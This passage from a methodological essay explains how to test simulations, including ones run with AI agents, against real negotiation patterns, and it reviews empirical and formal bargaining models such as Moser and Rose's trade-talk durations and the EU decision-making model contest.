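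The final version matched all four sets reasonably well but was less accurate on the Finnish data than the version that best fit that site. Its error for the age structure of males there was 0.298, compared with 0.088. A modeler with only the Finnish data would have preferred the 0.088 version, which is overfitted to one island.

The exercise also changed the model's rules. A male now had to be at least 30 days older than a rival to evict him from a territory, whereas before any older male could do so. The team dropped a starvation rule that had become redundant. Infanticide had no effect on the match with any pattern, so the patterns alone would have led the team to drop it too, but they kept it because biologists know that field voles kill young.

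The evidence for the final version is limited because all four sets were used in the fitting, which left none for an independent test. As the closest substitute, the team compared fitted values, such as territory size and age at first breeding, with biologists' published measurements and found them similar. Some of the matches were also easy to achieve. The average longest movement of a male was 41.9 meters in the model and 28.6 in the field, but this counted as a match because the accepted range extended to 47.6. The team also guessed parts of its map of the Finnish island, and errors there could have distorted the fitted values.

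When Topping and colleagues tested movement, they simulated the traps of the Swedish study and used only the simulated voles that those traps would have caught. Likewise, in a simulated negotiation, if historians know only the proposals that delegations announced, a researcher should compare them with the AI agents' public proposals and leave out what the agents wrote in private.

### Scoring the path of an AI simulation

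*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) discusses equifinality as a problem for simulations with AI agents too, and pattern-oriented modeling as an established way to reduce it. The method is harder to apply to AI agents because the modeler cannot be sure how the rival versions of the simulation differ. An agent instructed to distrust the other side might break off talks out of something like distrust, or because the instruction resembles stories in which talks fail.

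*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tests an explanation by changing the supposed cause and measuring the effect. It then checks whether the effect holds with other models and wordings, and whether the agents' recorded actions occur in the order the explanation requires. In the simulated peace talks, a researcher could remove the deadline and see whether collapses became rarer. This would show whether the deadline contributes to collapses in the simulation, but the researcher would still have to compare the simulation with patterns from real talks to establish whether it does so there too.

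In *SLALOM*, Lee and Seering (2026) propose a way to score the whole course of a simulation. They want to catch what they call the "stopped clock" problem, in which a simulation reaches the correct final state by an unrealistic path.

Lee and Seering's reference data come from 15 groups of four people who each designed a product over four meetings. They joined each group's meetings into one timeline from 0 to 100% and tracked three measures. Hierarchy is the inequality in how much members speak, which ranges from 0 to 0.75 in a group of four under the standard formula. Divergence is how much members' contributions differ in meaning. Cohesion is how closely their language styles match.

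For each point on the timeline, they calculated the groups' average and set an acceptable range of two standard deviations on either side. They call such a range a gate, after the gates a skier has to pass through in a slalom. The main gates correspond to four phases in a classic theory of group development:

| Phase | Point on the timeline | Average hierarchy | Average cohesion |
|---|---|---|---|
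| Forming | 25% | 0.48 | not given |
| Storming | 45% | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Norming | 70% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Performing | 98% | 0.35 | 0.42 |

A few people dominated these groups at first, but the conversation then became more equal. The members' language grew more alike, then drifted apart slightly at the end. A simulation that falls outside any gate drops out of the analysis. If 95% of real groups fall within each gate, and there are twelve independent gates (three measures at four phases), only 54% of real groups would pass them all. The measures are probably correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but a researcher should check how many human groups pass before rejecting simulations that fail.

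For the simulations that remain, Lee and Seering use dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes the timelines of two curves to line them up as closely as possible, without changing the order of events, and then compares them. Suppose the gap between two parties' demands in real talks is 10, 10, 6 and 2 at four successive points, and in a simulation it is 10, 6, 2 and 2. Compared point by point, the curves differ by 8 in total. With warping, the simulation's 10 lines up with both real 10s, both of its 2s line up with the real 2, and the difference falls to zero. Warping is sensible if the simulation simply moves faster than people do.

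Warping can also remove evidence about causes. If the real gap is 10, 10, 10 and 2, the parties made their concessions at the last moment, perhaps because of a deadline. If the simulated gap is 10, 2, 2 and 2, the agents made them early. The difference between these curves after warping is also zero. Lee and Seering interpret a small difference as a sign that the phases had the right order and relative duration, but their formula allows unlimited stretching, so it supports only the conclusion about order. Researchers applying the method to negotiations should limit how far the timeline can stretch or score the timing of concessions separately.

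Lee and Seering scored three trajectories, with lower scores meaning a closer match to the human groups. Trajectory A went through the expected phases and scored 0.049. Trajectory B stayed nearly flat and scored 0.096. Trajectory C scored 0.480. Its cohesion collapsed and its hierarchy rose to 0.7, which means that one member did almost all the talking.

All three trajectories were hypothetical and none came from AI agents, so the study tests the measure, not a simulation. It shows that the measure can separate a good path from a disastrous one when the researchers designed them to differ. It is unclear whether 0.096 is a bad score, because Lee and Seering do not report how a real group would score against the other fourteen.

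### Finding patterns in real negotiations

Gallagher and colleagues warn that researchers often choose patterns that are familiar to them. For the Belgian talks, one researcher might pick the five parties, the 239 days and De Wever's resignation in August. Another might pick which parties got their way on pensions and taxes. A simulation could match one list but not the other, and someone who has already seen the runs can favor the list it matches. Writing down the patterns and accepted ranges before the first run limits this. Holding a pattern back from the fitting isn't enough with AI agents, because of leakage.

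Limited data are a harder constraint. Lee and Seering had a record of what every group member said, but peace and coalition talks mostly happen in private and leave behind dates, leaks, public statements and a final text. Lee and Seering acknowledge that gate placement becomes arbitrary without frequent measurements. Statistics across many negotiations, such as how much longer talks last when more parties take part, are easier to get but reveal little about how any one negotiation unfolded.

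Schulze and colleagues consider independent prediction usually impossible for whole social and ecological systems, because researchers cannot run controlled experiments on them, do not know future conditions and cannot wait decades for the result. Researchers can instead check whether a simulation matches observed patterns. This may be the only way to test simulations of nuclear crises, but rare events also leave the fewest patterns to match.

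Some histories have no standard sequence. Lee and Seering state that their measure cannot properly evaluate simulations that branch or loop, and the Belgian talks, which stopped and restarted, would be such a case. Averaging makes the problem worse. If half of all crises calm down to a tension level of 0 and half escalate to 10, the average is 5, a level that no crisis reached. The standard deviation is also 5, so the gate runs from −5 to 15 and every result passes. Sorting the cases by branch would help, but 15 cases split among three branches leave only about five in each.

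Conditional patterns suit such histories better. For example, a researcher might find that after a party walks out, the others usually offer it something before it returns. A simulation can be tested on this whatever course its events take, and a single negotiation with four walkouts provides four tests.

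## How the number of parties changes real negotiations

Researchers can measure how the length of real negotiations changes with the number of parties. Among the Belgian governments formed after June 2024, the two-party Walloon one formed fastest, the three-party Flemish one took about three times as long, and the five-party federal one took longest. Three cases prove little, especially because the federal negotiators also had to bridge the country's two main language communities. But statistics on trade agreements and civil wars show a similar pattern, and they suggest a test for simulations. Adding veto players, meaning actors who must consent to any settlement, should make agreement slower or rarer.

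### Why more parties make agreement harder

Theorists long focused on bargaining between two sides. Zartman (1994), in *International Multilateral Negotiation*, doubted that their conclusions apply to larger talks. Two parties face each other as adversaries, but when there are several, some lead and others follow.

N parties form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so two parties have one relationship to manage, five have ten and twelve have 66. The number of possible coalitions of two or more parties roughly doubles with each new party, from 26 among five parties to more than 4,000 among twelve.

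In negotiations with many parties, the need for their consent is probably a bigger obstacle than their number alone. Cunningham (2006), in *Veto Players and Civil War Duration*, argues that additional veto players, meaning parties able to block a settlement, prolong wars because fewer settlements are acceptable to everyone, private information becomes a bigger problem, alliances shift, and parties have reasons to hold out. The same reasoning applies to most negotiations.

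Adding parties to a negotiation can quickly shrink the set of deals that everyone would accept. Suppose a deal settles five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Each party would accept 30% of them, and the parties' preferences are unrelated. Two parties would then both accept about 92 deals, three would all accept about 28, four about 8, and five only 2 or 3. The number falls faster if the parties want opposite things, and it stays the same if a new party wants exactly what an existing party wants.

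The parties also have to find these deals without knowing one another's limits. Each must guess the minimum that every other party would accept, so two parties make two guesses in total and five parties make 20. Forming blocs would simplify the negotiation, but parties that agree on taxes may disagree on pensions.

A party can gain by holding out, because the last to sign can demand the most when everyone else's gains depend on its signature. Even a party that doesn't hold out has to worry that another will. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) models a party that can either veto a deal for a private payoff s or let it through for a larger payoff b, which it receives only if no other party vetoes. If each of the others refrains with probability q, letting the deal through is worthwhile only if q is at least (s/b)^(1/(N − 1)), where N is the number of parties. If the deal is worth twice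 as much as the veto, the party needs to be 50% confident in its counterpart when there are two parties, 84% confident in each of the others when there are five, and 94% when there are twelve. In the formula, the parties' choices are independent, but in real talks they can reassure each other, so the formula is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Trade agreements

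Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, measured the effect using 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the day governments announced that talks would start and the day they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long it takes until something happens. The hazard is the rate at which talks that are still going on reach a deal. The model has the form

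h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where h₀(t) is a baseline rate that can rise and fall over time in any way, each x is a characteristic of the talks, and each β shows how strongly that characteristic speeds up or slows down a deal. A negative β means longer talks.

Moser and Rose estimated a β of −0.642 (standard error 0.13) for the natural logarithm of the number of countries. Doubling the number of countries therefore multiplies the rate at which negotiations conclude by 2^−0.642, or about 0.64, with a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 0.76.

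If 40% of two-party talks are unfinished after a certain time, the model implies that 56% of otherwise similar four-party talks are also unfinished (0.4^0.64). Converting the lower rate into a duration requires a further assumption. If the rate stayed constant over time, the four-party talks would last 1.56 times as long on average.

Negotiations between countries from different regions concluded at half the rate of those within one region (β = −0.687). A four-country negotiation across regions would conclude at about a third of the rate of a two-country negotiation within one. Talks ended sooner among richer countries and among countries more open to trade, while population had no measurable effect.

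The effect of the number of countries is less certain when the model also accounts for the special role of trade blocs.

| Additional factors in the model | Coefficient on log number of countries | Effect of doubling on the rate of concluding |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.642 | × 0.64 |
| Whether one party is itself a trade bloc | −0.497 | × 0.71 |
| Whether the EU takes part | −0.775 | × 0.58 |
| Trade bloc, EU and United States together | −0.504, not significant | × 0.71 |

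The last estimate has a standard error of 0.37, so it is compatible with no effect and with an effect larger than the original. The count of parties is also doubtful, because Moser and Rose count the countries that sign, while the European Commission negotiates trade deals for all EU members. An agreement can therefore have dozens of signatories but only two negotiating teams, and a simulation with one AI agent per signatory would have too many agents.

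The data also cannot show whether the slowdown continues steadily from three countries to thirty or comes mostly with the third. When Moser and Rose replaced the number of countries with a distinction between two and more than two, they estimated that bilateral talks concluded at 2.8 times the rate of the others. With both measures in the model, neither was significant at the 5% level.

### The world trade rounds

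Since 1947, governments have also negotiated trade in global rounds, first under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and then under its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Moser and Rose report the duration and number of participants for each of the first eight rounds.

| Round | Years | Participants | Duration in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
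| Torquay | 1950–51 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955–56 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960–62 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986–94 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | since 2001 | 153 in 2012, 166 in 2026 | over 300, without a concluding agreement |

Moser and Rose write that trade rounds grew consistently longer as participants were added, but Torquay had more participants than Geneva II or Dillon and took less than half as long. Sorting the rounds by date predicts their length slightly better than sorting them by size. The agenda grew over the same decades, from tariffs to subjects such as services and patents, and *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found that additional provisions significantly lengthen trade talks. Nine rounds are too few to separate the effects of size, date and agenda.

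The most recent WTO conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026, shows how a large group can get stuck. It closed without an overall declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reports that members also failed to extend a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) traces the deadlock to the United States, which wanted a long extension, and Brazil, which resisted anything beyond about two years. WTO decisions require consensus among all 166 members, as VOV World noted, so the other 164 could not outvote either country.

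A simulation of this dispute with only two agents could capture the quarrel, but it would miss other effects of group size, such as the chance that at least one of the 166 members will object to any given text.

### Civil wars and treaties

Cunningham's 2006 study used monthly data on all parties to every civil war begun since the Second World War, and found a strong correlation between the number of veto players and the length of the war. The book that followed, *Barriers to Peace in Civil War*, analyzes more than 200 wars. Its chapter *The effects of veto players on conflict severity* (Cunningham, 2011) gives the main result, that a civil war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as one with two.

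This sounds far stronger than the trade result, which also compares two parties with four, but it measures the share of very long wars, while the trade result measures the rate of ending. A modest change in the rate can greatly increase that share. Suppose that 10% of two-party wars last thirteen years. If doubling the parties multiplied the rate of ending by 0.64, as in trade, 23% of four-party wars would last that long, or 2.3 times as many. If only 2% of two-party wars last thirteen years, the same factor gives 8%, or about four times as many. Testing a simulation against the "four times" figure therefore requires the underlying percentages as well.

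Cunningham also compares Rwanda with neighboring Burundi. In Rwanda, the two sides started negotiating early, used battlefield results to judge how much they had to concede, and signed an agreement that could have ended the war, although the genocide of 1994 followed. In Burundi, the fighting lasted for years before negotiations began, and another decade passed before all the significant rebel groups had left the conflict. The comparison illustrates how an additional party can slow talks down, but the two countries also differed in ways other than their number of armed groups.

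The evidence from international treaties is weaker. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) used 168 multilateral agreements to test whether the number of parties affects how long negotiations last. The only effect the abstract reports is that when an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. The number of parties probably had no clear effect, since the abstract doesn't mention one.

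This may be consistent with Moser and Rose, because Simonelli's agreements were all multilateral, while many of their trade agreements were bilateral. If adding a third party causes most of the slowdown, a dataset without two-party talks would show little of it.

### Why the true effect may be larger or smaller

Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments had signed and reported to the WTO, so their sample leaves out talks that collapsed or were still under way when they collected their data. A negotiation that began in 2005 could enter the sample only if it finished within about four years. If large groups fail more often or take longer, the true slowdown is larger than the estimate of 0.64 implies. Cunningham's data have less of this problem because they cover wars whether or not anyone signed a settlement.

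The number of parties is also not random. Governments choose their partners, and after Yaoundé the World Economic Forum described a shift toward agreements among smaller coalitions of WTO members. If governments invite many parties only when a deal looks easy, the data understate the effect of size. In civil wars, the data could overstate it. Rebel groups have more time to split and form during a long war, so the correlation between the number of parties and duration may arise partly because longer wars produce more parties.

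Institutions can also reduce some of the effect. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states vote on laws, governments usually look for consensus even when a majority could decide. Häge built an agent-based model of this process in *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union*. In the model, negotiators try to avoid being isolated and outvoted by joining nearby positions until their group is large enough to block a decision. With 27 members, a decision needs 20 votes, so eight members can block it. Once every negotiator belongs to a blocking group, the groups compromise.

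An earlier version of the model reproduced the Council's high rate of consensus, which has hardly changed as the EU has grown. In the later version, Häge varied the membership from 6 to 30 and ran each combination of settings 100 times. Decision time rose almost in proportion to the number of members, because a larger Council needs a larger blocking group. Dividing the members into two opposed camps had no effect on speed. So enlargement may slow decisions without making them rarer, and a simulation that records only whether the members agree would show no effect of size.

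Häge limits the model to majority voting. When everyone has a veto, each member can block a decision alone, so the process the model describes no longer matters much.

### AI negotiations with more parties

Most experiments with AI negotiators keep the number of parties fixed. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) varied it in a game about a planned coastal sports zone in Scotland. A company negotiates with up to five other parties, including a ministry, a trade union and an environmental group, over five issues such as government funding and environmental protection. Each party has secret scores for every option and a minimum total score. After several rounds the company proposes a final deal, and a program checks whether it meets every party's minimum.

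The team then removed some of the players and left the rest of the game unchanged. The table gives the percentage of final deals that satisfied all the remaining parties.

| Number of parties | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 35 | 66 |
| 4 | 81 | 20 | 38 |
| 5 | 66 | 10 | not tested |
| 6 | 33 | 8 | 17 |

As expected, agreement became rarer with each added party. Adding a fourth party reduced GPT-4's success rate by a tenth, and adding a sixth cut it in half. Abdelnabi and colleagues added the parties in only one order, and each had its own demands, so the results cannot separate the effect of having a sixth party from the effect of that party's demands. Some failures among GPT-3.5 agents were simple mistakes, such as adding up scores wrongly or misjudging whether a deal met their own minimum.

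Because of errors of this kind, a simulation can easily reproduce the pattern for the wrong reason. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could settle on a whole number between 0 and 50 when no agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. Groups of four reached a valid consensus in 46.6% of runs, and groups of sixteen in only 33.3%. Most of the failures were timeouts after 50 rounds. A simulated peace conference running on the same models could fail more often as delegations join, and a researcher might attribute this to clashing interests when the agents were merely bad at coordinating.

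Both models were small, and the larger one succeeded far more often (67.4% against 15.8%). Stronger models' performance seems to decline less as groups grow. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the average score for negotiation quality fell from 36.4 to 30.7 when the simulation went from one buyer and one seller to several, but the drop was only 1.6 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) summarizes similar findings by De Marzo, Castellano and García. With Llama-3-70B, agents that can see one another's opinions stop converging on a common one at a group size of about 50, but agents using more capable models still converged at around 1,000.

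A simulation built on a weak model can reproduce the effect of party numbers on real negotiations because the model coordinates badly. The effect may disappear with a stronger model, which would mean it didn't come from the parties' interests.

The opposite problem is an agent that accepts everything. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) ran negotiations among five parties in which four had to agree and one secretly wanted the talks to fail. The agreement rate ranged from 41.5% to 99.5% depending on the model. GPT-5.4 Mini without extended reasoning had the highest rate, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own minimum, was 67.8%. Adding more veto players should have little effect if they will accept deals that are worse for them than no deal.

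A researcher can also change the number of veto players without changing the parties by using a different voting rule. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three representatives. One representative chose a final offer, and all three voted on it. In games with conflicting interests, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, each at the expense of one party, and 2 of 24 passed under unanimity.

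The direction of the effect matches the statistics on real negotiations, but the cause differs somewhat from the one in the theory. Every game included a plan that would have benefited all three parties, so the range of acceptable deals had not disappeared. In a second set of 60 games with another model, Qwen3, the party that stood to lose always asked for such a plan, and the proposer usually offered something else. Showing the proposer how many parties would gain from each plan raised the number of agreements from 6 to 31. Ali's proposers had one final offer, whereas real negotiators can often revise a proposal after a veto, so these games probably exaggerate how much unanimity reduces agreement.

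### Designing the test

These results suggest adding parties in several ways, so that the researcher can see why agreement changes.

| Change to the simulation | What changes | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a veto player with its own demands | More vetoes, fewer acceptable deals, longer discussions | Slower or rarer agreement |
| Add a veto player that wants the same as an existing one | One more veto, same acceptable deals | A smaller effect, mainly from holding out |
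| Add a party that speaks but has no vote | Only the length of the discussion | Little effect |
| Give no party any preferences | Only coordination remains | Nearly every run ends in agreement, whatever the group size |

If the last two versions fail about as often as the first, the simulation is measuring the language model's limits. In a game with fixed options, the researcher should also count the deals that meet everyone's minimum, because failure is the correct outcome when there are none. The researcher should also vary the order in which the parties join, so that one unusually demanding newcomer doesn't determine the result.

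The researcher can compare the size of the effect with that in real trade talks by fitting the same Cox model to the simulated talks. The model uses only the order in which talks conclude, so the simulation can count rounds even though Moser and Rose counted days. Since their sample contains only successful talks, the researcher should leave failed runs out of this comparison and report the failure rate separately. Detecting a factor of 0.64 with 80% probability takes about 160 concluded runs, half with two parties and half with four.

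The result depends on how the simulation measures time, though. If two-party and five-party talks both end after ten rounds in which everyone speaks once, the two-party talks contain 20 messages and the five-party talks 50. Counting messages would make the larger group slower simply because more agents take a turn, so the match with real negotiations would be built into the program. Counting rounds is a stricter test because it detects a slowdown only if the larger group needs more rounds to reach a deal.

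## Formal bargaining models tested on real decisions

A simulation that correctly predicts how long talks last can still be wrong about the deal they produce. Political scientists have built formal models that predict the content of particular decisions and compared the predictions with what governments decided. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita of New York University published one of the best-known models in 1984. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes that model and its successor.

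### The expected utility model

The modeler first turns the disputed issue into a scale, for example from 0 for no new limit on emissions to 100 for the strictest limit anyone has proposed. Experts on the case then list the actors and estimate three numbers for each. Position is where the actor's current demand lies on the scale, salience is how high a priority the issue has for it, and potential influence is how well it could persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as possible.

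In the model, each actor considers every other actor and decides whether to challenge its position. If A challenges B, B either gives in or resists. The probability that B resists equals B's salience, S, so an actor fights harder over an issue it cares about. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on the power of each side and the support each expects from third parties. The value of a challenge to A is

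S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win)

where U is the value A places on each result.

If A does not challenge, it expects a 50% chance that nothing changes and a 50% chance that B moves anyway. An actor that moves without pressure goes toward the median, the point with half of the actors' combined weight on either side. Such a move by B helps A if B is across the median from A and hurts A if B lies between A and the median.

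Suppose A values winning at 1, losing at 0, the status quo at 0.5 and a voluntary move by B toward A's position at 0.6. If B is on the far side of the median from A, waiting is worth 0.55 to A. If B is as powerful as A and has a salience of 0.2, challenging B is worth 0.9, because B will probably give in. If B's salience were 1, the challenge would be worth only 0.5, so A would wait.

The program makes this calculation from both sides and also estimates how each actor sees the other's options. Actors that lose or compromise take new positions, and the process ends with one predicted point on the scale.

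A complete model would also have to include bargaining within groups of three or more, and the number of such groups grows very quickly with each added actor. Bueno de Mesquita considers such a model practically unsolvable, so he replaces the full game with N(N − 1) two-player games. For the 17 actors in EU lawmaking before 2004 (15 member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament), that makes 272 games. Each pair has two games, one with each actor moving first, because nobody knows in advance which of them will. Other actors affect a game only through the support they would give each side. The model therefore leaves out deals that need three parties at once, such as one in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A.

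### The CIA's evaluation

The CIA applied the model to questions such as what policy Egypt would adopt toward Israel, when Brazil would hold its presidential election, and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. Stanley Feder, a longtime political analyst at the agency, reported in 1995 that the model was accurate about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita cites this rate for more than 1,700 cases, but he concedes that most published assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

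Kesten Green, whose experiments favored role-play over game theory, defended that conclusion against critics in *Embroiled in a conflict* (Green, 2002). He pointed out that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. By that measure, the model was no more accurate than the analysts.

In *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010), the model's author replied that Green had left out half of Feder's results. Feder separated forecasts that pointed in the right direction from forecasts that were exactly right.

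| | Right direction | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility model | about 90% | about 60% |
| Experts who supplied its inputs | about 90% | about 30% |

Feder also found that when the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right. These figures answer Green's objection if the scoring was fair to both sides, which is hard to judge. In a magazine profile quoted in *The New Nostradamus*, Feder says that even when the agency's own analyses were right, they were vague compared with the model's forecasts. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the model always produces a definite answer, while an analyst may write a paragraph that fits several outcomes.

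Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, also objected that anyone can score well on easy questions, and compared a 90% hit rate to forecasting no rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita answered by listing the questions, many of which do look difficult. But the CIA has declassified them without their dates, so outsiders cannot check how uncertain the answers were at the time.

A more serious objection, also from Tetlock, is that beating individual experts is easy, because averaging their opinions usually does so too. The experts may have known the actors' positions but combined them badly, in which case any sensible formula would have beaten them. To find out whether modeling the challenges between actors improves predictions, a researcher has to compare the model with a simple average of the same inputs.

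### A contest on shared data

A large group of political scientists made that comparison for the EU. Until then, researchers had mostly tested rival models on different cases, so a model's defenders could blame any failure on the choice of cases. The group interviewed people who knew the negotiations and built one dataset for all the models. It covers 162 disputed issues from 66 European Commission proposals, on subjects such as tobacco labels and student exchanges. For each issue, the researchers placed the final outcome and the positions of the 15 member states, the Commission and the Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100, and recorded how much each actor cared about the issue.

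The results appeared in *The European Union Decides* (2006). Its closing chapter, *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), sorts the models into three groups. Procedural models calculate which proposals would pass under the formal rules. Bargaining models assume that the actors settle most matters informally before any vote. Mixed models combine an informal stage with a formal one. Bargaining models predicted best and procedural models worst. Mixed models did worse the more procedural features they included.

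The overall winner was a bargaining model called the compromise model. It predicts that the outcome will be the average of the actors' positions, weighted by power times salience:

outcome = Σ(position × power × salience) / Σ(power × salience)

Suppose three governments disagree about the size of health warnings on cigarette packs.

| Government | Position | Power | Salience | Weight (power × salience) |
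|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 5 | 0.8 | 4 |

The predicted outcome is (0 × 10 + 40 × 2 + 100 × 4) / 16 = 30, while the plain mean of the three positions is 46.7. B is as powerful as A but has little effect on the prediction because it cares little about the issue.

The formula has some theoretical support. If each government's loss grows with the square of its distance from the outcome, the weighted average minimizes the total loss, with each government's loss multiplied by its weight. In the example, this total is 28,800 at 30 and about 33,200 at 46.7. Christopher Achen, who evaluated the models for the book, showed that the weighted average also approximates the Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in game theory. That solution is the deal that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over having no deal.

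The accuracy of the forecasts depends on the estimates of power and salience. If an expert rated C's power at 10 instead of 5, the prediction would rise from 30 to 44. To account for this uncertainty, Bueno de Mesquita reruns his own models with randomly varied inputs, which gives a range around each forecast.

The contest mostly measured power with the Shapley–Shubik index, which is based on how often an actor casts the deciding vote. With these scores, the compromise model typically missed the real outcome by 17 to 27 points, depending on the voting rule and the procedure (Achen's figures, reported by Golub, 2020, in *Power in the European Union*). If outcomes were spread evenly over the 0–100 scale, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average.

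The plain mean of the positions was just as accurate as the compromise model. Achen's own standard required a model to beat a very simple baseline, and Golub concludes that the contest's winner failed it. Schneider and colleagues are more forgiving because a plain mean does not explain why decisions end up in the middle. That matters for explanation, but someone who only wants a forecast can use the mean without estimating power and salience.

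The dataset also contains only proposals that reached a decision, leaving out those that the Commission withdrew and those still undecided when data collection ended. The compromise model assumes that there will be a deal and predicts where on the scale it will fall. Applied to the Belgian coalition talks, it could have predicted the level of a tax but not De Wever's resignation as formateur.

### Why the threat-based model did worse than before

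The contest included Bueno de Mesquita's expected utility model under the name "challenge model". It did only slightly better than the procedural models and much worse than the compromise model. In a smaller 1994 test, also on decisions by EU governments, it had done as well as the compromise model or a little better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

One explanation is that threats are rare in EU lawmaking. Governments usually prefer consensus, and their alliances change from issue to issue, so a government that bullies another today may need its support next month. Schneider and colleagues point out that a single line of conflict accounts for only a third of the variation in the actors' positions.

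Bueno de Mesquita agrees that the EU is the wrong setting for his model. In *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2004), he had already asked whether the models in such comparisons treat each issue as a single encounter or as part of a long relationship. He designed his own model for negotiations in which actors can coerce one another, and expects it to do less well where the same actors meet repeatedly and trade support across issues. The EU already had a policy to fall back on for 125 of the 162 issues, and he considers these the most cooperative cases.

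Both tests used EU decisions, so the setting can explain why the model did badly in 2006 but not why it had done well in 1994. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the model was lucky in the smaller sample, which is the more convincing explanation. A model of bilateral trades, in which two governments each give way on the issue that matters more to the other, also lost its 1994 advantage. On the larger dataset, the trades it predicted harmed other governments about twice as much as they helped them, which would have made consensus harder.

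### A new model tested by its own author

Bueno de Mesquita introduced his successor model in his 2009 book *The Predictioneer's Game* and published a test of it on EU decisions in 2011. An actor in this model does not know whether its opponent is a hawk, which would rather coerce than compromise, or a dove. It also does not know whether the opponent will fight back under pressure. It starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance and updates these beliefs as bargaining continues.

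The model also needs a fourth input, the actor's flexibility, which runs from 0 for an actor that refuses any compromise to 100 for one that would accept any deal. A proposal counts only if coercion succeeds or the move it demands, as a share of the scale, is smaller than the target's flexibility. The forecast is the average of the proposals that count, weighted by influence times salience and smoothed over neighboring rounds. This calculation is close to the compromise model, but it uses proposals instead of initial positions.

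The test used the same 162 issues and nine others for which an expert had estimated flexibility. For the 162 issues, Bueno de Mesquita had to set everyone's flexibility to 50. He also looked separately at 37 issues without a fallback policy and 111 issues that came from new laws, because he expected these to involve harder bargaining. The table gives the average error in points when every actor has equal influence, so salience alone determines the weights in the mean of the initial positions.

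| Issues | New model | Expected utility model | Weighted mean of initial positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with flexibility data | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| 37 without a fallback policy | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| 111 from new laws | 23.4 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 |

The new model was clearly better than the old one, but its lead over the weighted mean shrank from 2.9 points on nine issues to 0.4 on 111, and on all 162 it was 0.3 points worse. Bueno de Mesquita attributes this pattern to the more cooperative cases in the larger sets and to the missing flexibility data. Chance could also have produced it, since the standard error of the 2.9-point lead is about 4 points if the two methods' errors are unrelated.

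Replacing the real flexibility scores for the nine issues with 50 raised the model's average error from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice that of the weighted mean. The model may need good flexibility data, but nine issues are too few to show that it would do well with them. Flexibility is also hard to judge independently of the result. An expert who knows how the talks ended may remember the side that gave way as flexible, and the forecast would then rely partly on the outcome.

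The ranking also depends on the error measure. On all 162 issues, the new model's median error was 12.7 points, compared with 14.4 for the weighted mean. Its typical forecast was slightly better, but a few large misses raised its average error. Among the 37 issues without a fallback policy, the position of the median actor had the smallest median error, 5.0 points against 8.2 for the new model, but a larger average error. Bueno de Mesquita calls the choice of measure a matter of judgment, but researchers should make that choice before seeing the results.

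His model gave the same forecast as the weighted mean for 63 of the 162 issues, so its hawks, doves and threats made no difference to those forecasts.

*Bargaining power in the European Union* (Schneider, Finke and Bailer, 2010) also compared models on the same 66 decisions and found that one based on how much each actor cared about the issue did best. Bueno de Mesquita reports its average error as 19.5 points, lower than that of any method in his own test. Models that also included the actors' power resources were less accurate on average, although their forecasts were relatively often close to the exact outcome.

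### The trouble with power

Power scores do little to improve the forecasts. In Bueno de Mesquita's test, weighting the initial positions by formal power as well as salience gave an average error of 23.7 points, compared with 22.5 when every actor had equal influence. Golub reviews studies of which governments get their way in the EU and reports that those with more votes do no better than those with fewer, and sometimes do worse. Expert estimates of power offer little help, since 18 informants placed the Parliament's power anywhere from 0 to 75 on a 100-point scale under one procedure and from 44 to 100 under another.

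Golub therefore searched for the power scores that would make the compromise model most accurate, using an algorithm that tries many sets of scores, keeps the better ones and varies them. The most accurate scores gave some governments far more or less power than their votes did. He thinks these differences may reflect informal power, or basic faults in the model or the data.

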